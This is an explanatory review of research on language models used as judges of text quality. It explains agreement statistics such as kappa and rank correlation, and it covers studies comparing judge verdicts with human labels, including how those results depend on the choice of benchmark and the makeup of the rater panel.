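# Aligning AI judges with human assessments: machine learning research and its contrast with human-computer interaction research

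## What it means for a model's judgement to match people's

A judge model, or judge for short, is a language model that somebody asks to score, rank or label an output, most often a text that another model wrote. Researchers call the practice "LLM-as-a-judge", LLM being short for large language model, and it has become a common way to test chatbots, summarisers and other systems that produce free text. A judge is useful to the extent that its verdicts come close to those people would give. This closeness is the judge's alignment, and it always refers to a stated group of people, the panel whose verdicts researchers set beside the judge's. (The word has a larger use in AI research, for the effort to give AI systems the goals their makers intend. A judge can be well aligned in the narrow sense whatever its standing in the wide one.)

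An evaluation task starts with a set of outputs and a question about them. Suppose a newspaper wants to know whether a program summarises its articles accurately. The staff collect two hundred summaries and agree on a criterion, or quality to look for, which here is faithfulness to the article. Readers then give each summary a score or a category, called a human label. If the newspaper also cares about clarity and length, it can write a rubric, a document that lists all the criteria and describes each scoring level. The staff can average the labels to measure how good the program is and whether next month's version improves on it.

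### From word overlap to judge models

Marking arithmetic needs no reader, because a script can compare each answer with the one correct number. A summary has no single correct text. Nor has a translation, a story or a chatbot's reply, and for these open-ended tasks researchers long relied on counting shared words. BLEU, a measure from 2002 for machine translation, compares an output with a reference, a text that a person wrote for the same input. It takes the share of the output's single words that also occur in the reference (P1), then the same share for runs of two, three and four words (P2 to P4), and combines them with a penalty for outputs that are too short:

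BLEU = brevity penalty × (P1 × P2 × P3 × P4)^(1/4)

*ROUGE* (2004) introduced a related family of measures that count the words, word pairs and word sequences a machine's summary shares with summaries people wrote.

A made-up example shows the problem with both. The reference is "The city will close the old bridge for six weeks." An output with "six months" instead of "six weeks" matches 9 of 10 single words, 8 of 9 two-word runs, 7 of 8 three-word runs and 6 of 7 four-word runs, which gives it a BLEU score of 0.88 out of 1. "Repairs shut the crossing until mid-April" may be accurate, but it scores 0 because it shares no two-word run with the reference.

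*How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System* (Liu, Lowe and colleagues, 2016) gave a similar example from conversation. One speaker suggests going to see a movie. The reference reply turns the idea down in favour of something active, while a model's reply accepts it and mentions a new film about Turing. Both replies are sensible, but the model's gets a BLEU score of 0. When the researchers asked people to rate replies to Twitter messages, the best overlap measure had a rank correlation of 0.36 with the human ratings, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. On technical conversations about the Ubuntu operating system, no measure had a correlation significantly different from zero. By contrast, the ratings from two random halves of the human raters correlated at about 0.95. *Achieving Reliable Human Assessment of Open-Domain Dialogue Systems* (2022) reported negative correlations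 of −0.88 for BLEU with runs of up to four words and −0.80 for one version of ROUGE, so higher overlap went with lower human ratings.

These measures tracked human ratings less well in dialogue than in translation and summarisation, the tasks they were designed for, because dialogue allows such a wide range of acceptable replies. BLEU was also originally meant for use with several references per text. Later metrics, including BERTScore and BARTScore, replaced exact word matches with scores from small language models. *From Generation to Judgment* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2024), which traces this history, notes that these metrics still did not measure qualities such as helpfulness and fairness well.

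Human graders can assess such qualities, but they are slow and expensive. In *Can Large Language Models Be an Alternative to Human Evaluation?*, Chiang and Lee (2023) paid an English teacher US$140 to rate 200 short stories, and the work took over a week from recruitment to results. The best model they tried did the same job in a few hours for less than US$5. Human evaluation is also hard to repeat, because a second team can seldom hire the same raters, and raters who have seen a task before may answer differently. The teachers in the study said they had needed a while to settle their standards.

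Chiang and Lee were among the first to propose a language model as the substitute, at about the same time as several other groups. They gave the model the same instructions, story and question that the teachers received. Half of the 400 stories came from human writers and half from GPT-2, an early and much weaker language model. The teachers rated the human-written stories higher on all four qualities (grammar, cohesion, likability and relevance to the writing prompt), and so did ChatGPT and text-davinci-003, the two strongest models in the test. Two weaker models did not clearly rate either group higher, which suggests that the idea was not workable until models became capable enough.

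### One judgement from start to finish

In direct assessment, the judge scores one output at a time against a criterion. For the faulty summary of the bridge closure, someone writes a prompt asking the model to give a short reason and then rate the summary's faithfulness to the article from 1 (the summary contradicts the article) to 5 (the article supports every statement). A script adds the article and the summary below the prompt and sends it all to the model. The model replies with a few sentences, perhaps explaining that the closure lasts six weeks in the article but six months in the summary, and ends with a 2. The script extracts the 2 and stores it as the verdict.

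Human grading doesn't need that last step, because a rater picks a number from a fixed set of options. A model writes free text, which may not contain a usable score. In Chiang and Lee's test, when asked to rate how enjoyable a story was, ChatGPT sometimes declined and replied that an AI cannot experience enjoyment. The researchers asked again until it produced a number.

*LLMs-as-Judges* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2024) describes four inputs to any such request: the type of evaluation, the criteria, the item and, optionally, a reference. The judge can return a result, an explanation of it and suggestions for improving the item. The newspaper's prompt includes the article as source material but no reference summary. If it had included an editor's summary, the judge could have compared the two summaries, but it might have marked down a good one for making different choices. For the result,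 *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) lists scales ranging from 1–3 to 0–100, yes-or-no questions such as whether an article supports a given sentence, and multiple choice.

In pairwise comparison, the judge sees two outputs and chooses the better one. The newspaper's prompt would contain the article, the summary with "six months", the summary about repairs until mid-April, and the question of which summary is more faithful. The judge would answer "the second". Some prompts allow only "the first" or "the second" as answers. Others also allow a tie, and some distinguish a tie between two good outputs from a tie between two bad ones, which helps when the user needs to know whether either is fit to print. To compare two summarisers, the newspaper would have the judge compare their summaries of each article and count how often each summariser wins.

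Direct assessment can show that a summary is unacceptable, whereas the winner of a pairwise comparison may just be the less bad of two. Pairwise comparison helps when the difference between outputs is too small for a five-point scale, and Gu and colleagues cite work in which models came closer to human verdicts when they compared outputs than when they scored them. The two formats can also contradict each other. *LLMs-as-Judges* points out that a judge may give one answer a 5 and another a 4, yet not prefer the first when it compares them directly. It may also prefer A to B and B to C without preferring A to C. A finding about how well a judge matches people therefore applies to the format researchers tested.

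### Measures of agreement

Once a judge and a person have labelled the same items, the simplest comparison is percent agreement, the share of items on which they give the same label. Suppose that both of them pass or fail 100 answers, with these results:

| | Human passes | Human fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge passes | 80 | 10 | 90 |
| Judge fails | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Total | 85 | 15 | 100 |

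The human and the judge agree on 80 passes and 5 failures, so percent agreement is 85%. A judge that passed every answer without reading it would also reach 85%, because the human passed 85 answers.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the judge and the human would agree if each kept their own overall share of passes and failures but assigned them at random. In the example, the judge passes 90% of answers and the human passes 85%, so both would pass the same answer 0.90 × 0.85 = 76.5% of the time and both would fail it 0.10 × 0.15 = 1.5% of the time. Chance agreement is therefore 78%, and kappa is (0.85 − 0.78) / (1 − 0.78) = 0.07 / 0.22, or about 0.32. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance, which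 is what the judge that passes everything would get. The low kappa here is consistent with the table, where the judge caught only 5 of the 15 answers the human failed. A newspaper that used this judge to stop bad summaries would print two out of every three of them.

The same percentage agreement can give a much higher kappa. If the two had both passed 45 answers and both failed 40, with the same 15 disagreements, chance agreement would be 50% and kappa 0.70. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a benchmark of undesirable conduct in AI systems' replies, reports a similar case, in which six people and a judge model decided whether replies violated a rule. Agreement was 86.7%, hardly more than in the worked example, and kappa was 0.71, which implies chance agreement of only about 54%. People who labelled the same replies agreed with one another at a kappa of 0.76, which provides a human baseline for the judge's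 0.71.

Without such a baseline, it is hard to say what counts as a good kappa. Many papers use a scale that Landis and Koch proposed in 1977. *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) gives it as 0.21 to 0.40 for "fair" agreement, 0.41 to 0.60 for "moderate", 0.61 to 0.80 for "substantial" and anything higher for "almost perfect". The two statisticians based these cut-offs on their own opinion, not on data. Kappa also depends on how common each label is, so values from two sets of items with different shares of failures are not directly comparable. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review, found kappas from 0.59 to 0.88 in ten studies. The study with the lowest kappa still had 80% raw agreement, on items where one category dominated. When failures are rare, a few labels can also change kappa a lot. If the judge in the worked example had caught two more of the failures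 the human had marked, agreement would have risen from 85% to 87%, and kappa from 0.32 to 0.44.

Percentage agreement and kappa can differ for reasons other than chance agreement. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) compared 21 judge models with human labels on MT-Bench, a widely used set of chatbot answers, and found agreement of 79% to 85% but kappas of only 0.38 to 0.51. They attribute the difference to chance agreement, which they estimate at about one in three. At that level, however, 85% agreement would give a kappa above 0.75. Much of the gap more likely arises because their percentage excludes every pair that a human rater called a tie, while their kappa keeps ties as a label. Their advice to report a chance-corrected figure is sound, but the difference between the two figures shows the effect of chance only when both cover the same items.

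On a scale with several steps, plain kappa and percent agreement treat a 4 against a 5 the same as a 1 against a 5. Weighted kappa counts larger disagreements more heavily. With quadratic weights, the usual choice, a difference of one step counts as 1, two steps as 4 and four steps as 16. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) used weighted kappa for one of three scores that judge models gave to attempts at finding scientific laws, because exact matches understated how close the judge's scores were to those of five experts. The judge's weighted kappa was 0.84, within the range of 0.74 to 0.90 among the experts themselves.

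Cohen's kappa compares two raters. Krippendorff's alpha can compare any number, and it also handles ordered scales and items that some raters skipped. It equals 1 minus the ratio of the observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance, so a value below 0 means that raters disagree more than they would by chance. For the 100 answers above, alpha is also 0.32. Chiang and Lee's three teachers reached an alpha of 0.33 on the grammar of the human-written stories. On likability, their alpha was 0.08 for the human-written stories and −0.21 for GPT-2's stories, so there was hardly any shared human opinion for a judge to match.

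Rank correlation measures whether the judge puts the items in the same order as the person. Kendall's tau, one common form, is the share of item pairs that the two raters order alike minus the share that they order differently. If a person scores four answers 5, 4, 3 and 2 and the judge scores them 4, 3, 2 and 1, the rank correlation is 1 because the order is identical, but percent agreement is 0 and kappa is −0.23. Pearson's correlation, which measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line, can also be high when a judge is always too harsh. Han and colleagues illustrate this with an imagined judge that marks everything 0.3 points too low and has a correlation of 0.95 with people but a kappa of 0.45. In their test of 54 models, 36 had a correlation of at least 0.80 with human scores, but only 27 of these also agreed with people at least about as well as people agreed with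 one another.

A judge that is consistently harsher than people can still be useful, depending on what the scores are for. ChatGPT gave GPT-2's stories an average likability score of 1.59 and the teachers gave them 2.59, but both rated the human-written stories much higher. Chiang and Lee argue that such a comparison is meaningful as long as the same evaluator rates both sets of stories. That is enough for ranking two systems, but not for deciding whether an answer passes. *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of legal reasoning in German law, therefore reports correlations for the order of the answers, the average size of the judge's errors in grade points, and kappa for pass/fail decisions.

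A model can also agree with people about which group of texts is better on average but agree much less about individual texts. The teachers and text-davinci-003 agreed on which group of stories was better for both relevance and grammar, but for single stories, Kendall's tau between them was about 0.4 for relevance and between 0.12 and 0.14 for grammar. Two teachers compared with each other also agreed only weakly on grammar. A researcher could accept this judge for deciding which of two systems writes better stories, but a writer would learn little from it about whether a particular story is good.

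### Two research aims

Machine learning research mostly pursues alignment to build a judge that can replace the human label, so that a team can evaluate thousands of outputs without asking anyone. Human-computer interaction research, which studies how people work with computers, mostly aims to build a tool that helps a person judge, while that person remains the final evaluator, whose verdict counts when person and model differ. *LLMs-as-Judges* covers both aims. It presents judge models as a way to replace human evaluators, and it also describes systems in which the two work together, at greater cost and on a smaller scale, so that people can correct the model's biases. A single paper can also combine the two aims. Chiang and Lee in effect tested whether a model could replace the teachers as evaluators, yet they write that they do not intend to replace human evaluation. They recommend using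 the model for quick checks during development and people for the assessment before a system goes into use.

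## Agreement studies: comparing model scores with human labels

Most of the evidence on judge models comes from one research design. Researchers collect human labels for a set of outputs, run the judge on the same outputs, and report how closely the two sets of labels match. They then compare the result with the human baseline.

A recent example is *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?*, in which five experts labelled a sample before AI judges scored the whole benchmark. For memorisation, the judge's kappa with the experts' combined labels was 0.77, while kappas between pairs of experts ranged from 0.62 to 0.88. For validity, the judge's kappa was 0.82, at the bottom of the experts' range of 0.82 to 0.91. The researchers concluded that the judges could score the rest.

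These checks often use small samples. In *EUDAIMONIA*, each pair of human raters had only 30 replies in common, and the three pairs' kappas ranged from 0.63 to 0.93. The human baseline of 0.76 is therefore a rough estimate, so the finding that the judge came within 0.05 of it is also uncertain.

### MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena

Zheng, Chiang and colleagues reported the best-known early study of this kind in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023). For MT-Bench they wrote 80 questions, ten in each of eight categories such as writing, maths and coding. Every question has a follow-up that builds on the first answer. In one, the model has to write a travel blog post about Hawaii and then rewrite it so that every sentence starts with the letter A. They collected answers from six models, ranging from GPT-4, OpenAI's strongest model at the time, down to LLaMA-13B, which had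 not been trained as an assistant.

The raters were 58 people, mostly graduate students, from more than ten universities. They earned $20 for judging 20 questions. For each question, they saw answers from two unnamed chatbots and voted for the better one or for a tie. They were asked to use the tie button sparingly. They cast about 3,000 votes in total.

The second panel was very different from the first. It consisted of visitors to Chatbot Arena, a public website, who were not selected, trained or paid. Visitors ask two unnamed chatbots a question of their own and vote for the better reply before learning which chatbot is which. Zheng and colleagues sampled 3,000 of the site's first 30,000 votes, which came from 2,114 internet addresses.

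GPT-4 judged every pair twice, with the answers in opposite orders, because models tend to favour one position. The researchers tested this tendency directly, along with the effect of length. They recorded a preference only if GPT-4 chose the same answer both times, and a tie if its two verdicts conflicted.

The study defined agreement as the probability that GPT-4 and a randomly chosen rater give the same verdict on a randomly chosen question. One calculation counts a tie as a third possible verdict, and the other leaves out ties, including GPT-4's conflicting verdicts.

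| | With ties | Without ties |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and a rater, first answers | 66% | 85% |
| Two raters, first answers | 63% | 81% |
| GPT-4 and a rater, follow-up answers | 66% | 85% |
| Two raters, follow-up answers | 67% | 82% |
| GPT-4 and an Arena voter | 64% | 87% |
| Random guessing | 33% | 50% |

The often-repeated finding that GPT-4 agrees with people more than 80% of the time comes from the right-hand column, which excludes ties. For the first answers, that column covers only 859 of 1,343 comparisons. The excluded comparisons, more than a third of the total, were probably the closest ones. Correcting for chance agreement, using the rates in the bottom row, gives a kappa of about 0.70 without ties and 0.49 with them.

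GPT-4's four-point lead over the human baseline does not make it a better rater than a person, because any judge that sides with the majority gains an advantage on this measure. Suppose two of three people prefer answer A. Only one of the three pairs agrees, so human agreement is one third, but a judge that also votes for A agrees with two of the three people. Zheng and colleagues calculated the limit of this gain. On the first answers, individual raters matched the majority verdict in 90% of non-tied votes, which is the ceiling for a judge's agreement with individuals. GPT-4's 85% lies between the baseline and this ceiling.

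The same mismatch affects newer studies. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) re-examined judges on three benchmarks, including summaries of computer code and the short messages in which programmers describe their changes. When researchers compared judges with pooled human labels, the judges often seemed to equal or beat people. When they used a matched human baseline instead, people did better overall on all three benchmarks.

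The choice of chatbots also affected the MT-Bench result. GPT-4 and the raters agreed on about 70% of non-tied votes when two chatbots were close in quality and nearly 100% when they were far apart. A set that includes both GPT-4 and LLaMA-13B has many pairs that are easy to judge, but a developer comparing this month's version of a system with last month's has mostly hard ones and should expect agreement closer to 70%.

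Agreement also depended on who the human raters were. The researchers rated some answers themselves, and on first answers GPT-4 agreed with them on 92% of non-tied votes, seven points more than with the recruited raters.

When a rater's vote differed from GPT-4's, the voting page displayed GPT-4's explanation. Raters called it reasonable in 75% of these cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%. Zheng and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 could help people judge better. But because nobody checked whether the rater or GPT-4 was right, the results could also mean that the explanations were persuasive but wrong.

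### Agreement across tasks

*LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues, 2024) covers kinds of judgement beyond preferences between chatbot answers. The researchers combined 20 existing human-labelled datasets, with more than 70,000 items, into JUDGE-BENCH. They gave eleven models the instructions that the human raters had followed, or a reconstruction where the originals no longer existed. For categorical labels, they measured agreement between models and humans with kappa. Where several people had rated each item, they also estimated an upper bound, the agreement between one rater and the raters' combined label.

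These are some of the results for GPT-4o, the model with the best results overall:

| Task | Kappa with human labels | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Which answer follows the instruction better | 0.84 | not available |
| Whether a summary is factually consistent | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Which strategy a piece of reasoning uses | 0.42 | 1.00 |
| Quality of replies in conversations on set topics | 0.05 | 0.58 |
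| Whether a chatbot conversation is safe | −0.24 | 0.27 |

The average kappa was 0.28, but hardly any of the individual tasks had a kappa close to that. Although people also disagreed about safety, the upper bound does not account for most of the variation. For example, GPT-4o did poorly on the reasoning task even though that task had a perfect upper bound.

Some of the poor results on safety and medical questions came from models that declined to answer or gave an explanation instead of a verdict. Bavaresco and colleagues replaced each missing verdict with a random label, but random labels only pull kappa towards zero. A clearly negative value therefore means that the verdicts the model did give matched the raters' less often than chance would predict.

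For graded labels, the researchers measured agreement by rank correlation, and GPT-4o averaged 0.50. All models' ratings of how engaging a text was correlated poorly with people's, while GPT-4o did best on acceptability and verbosity. No model was always the best judge. For example, in deciding whether sentences were grammatically acceptable, GPT-4o had a kappa of 0.34, while the much smaller Mixtral 8x7B had 0.55.

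Every model correlated better with non-expert raters than with experts. Bavaresco and colleagues suggest that non-experts may rely more on surface features, which models pick up easily, but they call this speculative. Experts and non-experts mostly rated different datasets, so the tasks may explain part of the difference.

The models also matched people better on human-written text than on machine-written text. *BenGER* reports a similar result for German law, where the judge's pass/fail kappa was 0.60 on 30 answers by people and 0.40 on 15 answers by models. The samples are small, but judges are mostly used on machine-written text, so a team that validates its judge on human-written examples may overestimate how well the judge matches people.

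Low agreement in JUDGE-BENCH can come from a weak judge or from a question without a clear answer. *Judging the Judges* (Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024) largely removed the second possibility by using trivia questions with short reference answers. Nine models answered 400 questions each, and people marked the answers correct or incorrect. Three raters marked a sample of 1,200 answers, and their individual marks matched the majority verdict 98.5% of the time. Eleven language models and two simple string-matching rules then did the same marking.

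The researchers measured agreement with Scott's pi. Unlike kappa, it estimates chance agreement from the two raters' pooled share of passes, which lowers the score of a judge that passes many more answers than people do. The human raters scored 0.96 against their majority verdict. The best judges, Llama 3 70B and Llama 3.1 70B, scored 0.88, and GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.87.

Even these judges gave some of the nine models a total score up to 5 points away from the human one, on a scale of 100. Errors affect the total most when they all go in the same direction. Suppose a judge and a person disagree on 20 of 400 answers, which is 95% agreement. The judge's total is 5 points too high if it wrongly passes all 20, but exactly right if it wrongly passes ten and wrongly fails ten, because the errors cancel. Thakur and colleagues also report judges with more than 90% agreement whose scores were over 10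 points off. The 90% must be an average over several models, because the score on any one set of answers can't be off by more than the percentage of disagreements.

The researchers estimated that most judges tended to mark an answer correct when uncertain. One question asks for the five monarchs of the House of Tudor. An answer that names James I in place of Henry VIII is wrong, and GPT-4 Turbo caught 98% of errors of this kind. It caught only 34% of underspecified answers, such as one that lists "Edward, Mary, and Elizabeth" without their numbers, which the study's rules also counted as wrong.

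### Large comparisons of judges

In the October 2025 study that tested 54 judges, Han and colleagues used 1,994 answers to questions from six collections, including technical support queries and company documents. Three raters with relevant expertise compared each answer with a reference and marked it as wrong, partly right or right. The raters had first completed a 350-task pilot, which required 80% accuracy. The average kappa between pairs of raters was 0.801.

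To reach the top tier, the 36 judges with a correlation of at least 0.80 also had to pass a second test. It asked whether a judge would stand out in a group with the three raters:

z = (judge's average kappa with the raters − average kappa among the raters) / standard deviation of the kappas among the raters

Han and colleagues called a judge "human-like" if its z was between −1 and 1, and "super-consistent" if it was above 1. The 23 human-like judges and four super-consistent judges form the top tier of 27.

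The top tier is easier to reach than it sounds. Its kappas range from 0.753 to 0.813, and only five of the 54 judges reached the human figure of 0.801. One judge with a kappa of 0.780 has a z-score of almost zero, so the calculation must have used a human average close to 0.78. Han and colleagues write that this average changes depending on which judge is in the group, although their formula includes only the pairs of people. The standard deviation is also calculated from only three kappas. The top tier would have had 18 judges with a cut-off of 0.5 instead of 1, and 33 with a cut-off of 1.96.

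The four "super-consistent" judges exceeded the human baseline by 0.012 at most. Han and colleagues give two possible explanations, either of which would produce the same kappa. These models may identify the correct verdict more reliably than a single rater does, or they may follow the majority view and miss the subtleties that lead people to disagree.

Norman and colleagues tested fewer judges on more varied labels. In March and April 2026 they collected about 541,000 judgements from 21 models on three benchmarks. MT-Bench contributed 2,391 comparisons with human preferences. JudgeBench has 350 items in areas such as maths and coding, labelled by which answer is objectively correct. RewardBench has 2,981 pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer.

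Kappa can depend heavily on the order in which a benchmark presents answers. The usual RewardBench set-up puts the preferred answer first in every pair, so the correct verdict is always "the first". Observed agreement then equals chance agreement, and kappa is zero for every judge, however good. Norman and colleagues randomised the order and got kappas from 0.62 to 0.90.

On MT-Bench, kappa was 33 to 41 percentage points lower than percent agreement for all 21 judges, most likely because percent agreement leaves out ties and kappa includes them. Earlier MT-Bench results fit this explanation, since counting ties lowered GPT-4's agreement with raters from 85% to 66%. The lower figure is equivalent to a kappa of 0.49, and the best judges of 2026 had kappas of 0.48 to 0.51. On RewardBench, where the labels include no ties and the judges made few errors, the gap averaged about 10 points.

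The ranking of the judges changed a great deal from one benchmark to another:

| Judge | MT-Bench kappa (rank) | JudgeBench kappa (rank) | RewardBench kappa (rank) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.511 (1) | 0.841 (2) | 0.898 (1) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.489 (2) | 0.875 (1) | 0.879 (4) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.465 (5) | 0.283 (20) | 0.769 (17) |
| Minimax M2.7 | 0.430 (17) | 0.715 (5) | 0.834 (10) |
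| Mixtral 8x22B | 0.392 (20) | 0.271 (21) | 0.679 (19) |

Llama 3.3 70B fell furthest, by 15 places in the full results and 14 in the paper's abstract. Some of this movement in rank is probably noise. The MT-Bench scores for fifth and 15th place differ by only 0.03, and Norman and colleagues give no margins of error. But Llama's kappa fell from 0.465 to 0.283, which is too large a drop to dismiss as noise, particularly since most judges scored higher on JudgeBench than on MT-Bench. Predicting which answer people prefer is a different skill from finding the correct one, and MT-Bench hardly separates models with both skills from models with only the first.

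The researchers also gave 17 of the judges the same items three to five times. The judges mostly repeated their verdicts, with an average alpha of 0.94 on MT-Bench. But a repeatable judge isn't necessarily useful, since one that always picked the first answer would be perfectly repeatable. Qwen 3 8B was the most repeatable judge, with an alpha of 0.992, and also the most biased by position. Every pair appeared in both orders, so a judge that ignored position would choose the first answer half the time. Qwen's share was 19 percentage points away from that. Gemini 2.5 Flash had an alpha of 0.988 and a position bias of 12.5 points.

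Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, found a similar split with two small, locally run models. Each model scored 300 short answers three times on a scale from 0 to 100. Llama 3 8B gave identical scores all three times for 97.3% of the answers, and Qwen2.5 7B for 92.3%, but their correlations with the average of nine human raters were only 0.275 and 0.340. Pairs of human raters correlated at 0.967 on average, so disagreement among them cannot explain the low correlations. Llama's scores were also 23 points too high on average. Both judges are weak by current standards, but the result shows that a developer cannot tell whether scores are right by repeating a test.

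An overall position bias near zero can also be misleading, because a judge's individual verdicts may still depend on order. In the study by Norman and colleagues, Minimax M2.7 was 2 points away from an even split, yet it changed its verdict on 18% of MT-Bench pairs when the order changed. The changes went in both directions and mostly cancelled out. Across the 17 judges, the share of changed verdicts rose from 10% on MT-Bench to 17% on JudgeBench, the harder benchmark, although Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro changed a smaller share on JudgeBench.

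Answer length had almost no effect on the verdicts by the study's measure. The correlation between a judge's verdicts and the difference in length between the two answers was below 0.011 for all 21 judges. Norman and colleagues warn that they used one prompt and one measure, so other rubrics could give a different result. They also switched off or limited the built-in reasoning of several models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to keep the comparison even. These models may do better in ordinary use, especially on maths and coding.

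They use these results to derive a minimum check for any new judge. The check requires a chance-corrected agreement figure, both answer orders, at least three repetitions and at least two benchmarks, one with preference labels and one with correctness labels. A team whose judge is highly repeatable should still test it for position bias before calling it reliable.

### Single items and system rankings

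Researchers measure agreement at two levels. At the item level, they compare the labels one by one, and at the system level, they compare the system rankings those labels produce. A judge can do well at one level and badly at the other.

Suppose a newspaper tests two summarisers on 100 articles each. Its staff pass 80 summaries from the first and 75 from the second. Two judges then label the same 200 summaries:

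| | Staff | Judge 1 | Judge 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First summariser, passes | 80 | 70 | 70 |
| Second summariser, passes | 75 | 75 | 65 |
| Agreement with staff | | 95% | 70% |
| Kappa with staff | | 0.87 | 0.26 |

Judge 1 makes only ten mistakes, but in each one it fails a good summary from the first summariser, perhaps because that summariser writes in an unusual format. The judge therefore ranks the wrong system first. Judge 2 makes 60 mistakes. For each summariser, it fails 20 good summaries and passes 10 bad ones, so both scores fall by 10 points and the order stays correct. Errors that change every system's score equally do not affect the ranking, however many there are, but a few errors on only one system can reverse it when the systems are close.

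The trivia study contains a real case of the second kind. Mistral 7B had a Scott's pi of only 0.66, and a rule that passed any answer containing the reference text had 0.64. But their rankings of the nine models correlated with the human ranking at 0.98 and 0.99, about as well as GPT-4 Turbo's. Thakur and colleagues conclude that a cheap method can be enough when the aim is only to learn which model is better.

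Research on search engines provides a more extreme case. People label documents as relevant or irrelevant to a query, and researchers rank search systems by how many relevant documents they return. *Topic-Specific Classifiers are Better Relevance Judges than Prompted LLMs* (2025) included a baseline that kept an initial set of 256 human judgements and marked every remaining document irrelevant without reading it. Its alpha with the human labels was −0.34, which is worse than chance, but its ranking of systems still had a correlation of up to 0.70 with the ranking from human labels. A correlation of that size therefore does not prove that a judge can recognise a relevant document.

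Judges with similar item-level agreement can also produce very different rankings. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026), a preregistered study, compared five judges with human votes on 4,000 contests among nine systems. The median kappa was 0.217. The judges' Kendall's tau values imply that, of the 36 possible pairs of systems, two judges put two pairs each in the wrong order, two put six each, and one put 15. A majority vote of all five did no better than the best single judges. Two inexpensive models agreed with people more closely than two larger models from Anthropic.

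In that study, random errors at each judge's own error rate could have produced any of the five rankings. With only nine systems, the ranking alone can't show whether a judge favours some of them. The problem is worse with fewer systems. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three judges and three people all gave the same ranking to three ways of prompting a model on human rights cases. This is weak evidence because three items have only six possible orders. The best judge's rank correlation with people's scores was only 0.33.

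A high correlation across all systems may also hide errors in ranking the top ones, which are usually the ones people are choosing between. If a judge swaps the best two of nine systems and ranks the rest correctly, tau is still 0.94. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) cites work by Clarke and Dietz in which model-based judgements of search results did not reliably identify the best systems. The paper leaves open whether judges can detect small but meaningful differences between strong systems.

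### What a match leaves open

An agreement study can show that a judge matched one panel's labels on one set of items, but not that those labels were right. Bavaresco and colleagues point out that people and models may agree because they share a bias, in which case a high kappa would reflect a mistake they both make. Adding more judges does not solve this problem, because judges can agree with one another in a pattern that people do not share, as they did in the human rights study.

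Preference labels are particularly weak evidence that an answer is correct. In the study by Norman and colleagues, GPT-4o ranked eighth of 21 judges at matching human preferences on MT-Bench but 18th, with a kappa of 0.31, on JudgeBench, where one answer is objectively right.

A judge's agreement with the labels on one task may not carry over to another task that looks similar. When Han and colleagues had 54 judges compare answers with a reference, Mixtral 8x22B had the highest kappa. When Norman and colleagues had it choose between pairs of answers, it came 20th on MT-Bench and last on JudgeBench.

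Even within one task, the sample may lack the items on which a judge fails. Thakur and colleagues tested their judges on a pretend model that replied "Yes" or "Sure" to every trivia question. Llama 2 70B, which had agreed fairly well with people on ordinary answers, marked a significant number of these replies correct. Researchers could not have predicted this from its agreement on the ordinary answers, because none of the nine real models answered that way.

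## Studies of the human labels: who rated, and how much raters differ

How closely an AI judge agrees with human labels depends on who supplied the labels as well as on the judge. Most benchmarks merge all the ratings of an item into a single label, which hides the raters' influence. SummEval, a 2021 collection of machine-written news summaries, is a rare exception because it has separate ratings from two panels for the same texts. Sixteen programs each summarised the same 100 articles. Three experts and five crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks online, rated each of the 1,600 summaries from 1 to 5 on coherence, consistency with the article, fluency and relevance.

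### Experts and crowdworkers

Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, had one judge score every summary and compared its scores with each panel's average. The judge was the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, a model that anyone can download. These are the correlations:

| | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge and expert average | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.59 |
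| Judge and crowd average | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| Expert average and crowd average | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| One expert and the other two | 0.72 | 0.93 | 0.79 | 0.60 |
| One crowdworker and the other four | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.61 |

This judge would look useful to a researcher who had only the expert labels and useless to one who had only the crowd labels. The crowdworkers agreed with each other, with each one's scores correlating above 0.6 with those of the other four. A better judge would not have helped, since the experts predicted the crowd's scores no better than the judge did. Across six sizes of Qwen2.5, the average correlation with the experts rose from 0.13 for the smallest model to 0.55 for the largest, while the correlation with the crowd never exceeded 0.06.

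To learn what the crowd was rating, Narayanan calculated how much of the variation in scores depended on which program wrote the summary. It was 18% to 34% for the experts but about 1% for the crowd, the same as chance would produce. The crowd's scores varied more with the article (11% to 16%, against 6% by chance), so summaries of the same article tended to get similar scores whichever program wrote them. The crowd's scores were therefore no help in choosing between summarisers, however consistent the raters were.

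Researchers often correct a correlation for noise in the human labels:

corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of the panel's average)

Reliability estimates how closely the panel's average would match the average of a second panel of the same kind and size. For coherence, it was 0.79 for the experts and 0.83 for the crowd. The correction therefore raises the judge's correlation with the experts from 0.57 to 0.64, and its correlation with the crowd from 0.030 to 0.033. The formula adjusts only for random differences between raters. If five people consistently rate something other than what the researcher had in mind, they agree with one another, so reliability is high and the correction changes almost nothing.

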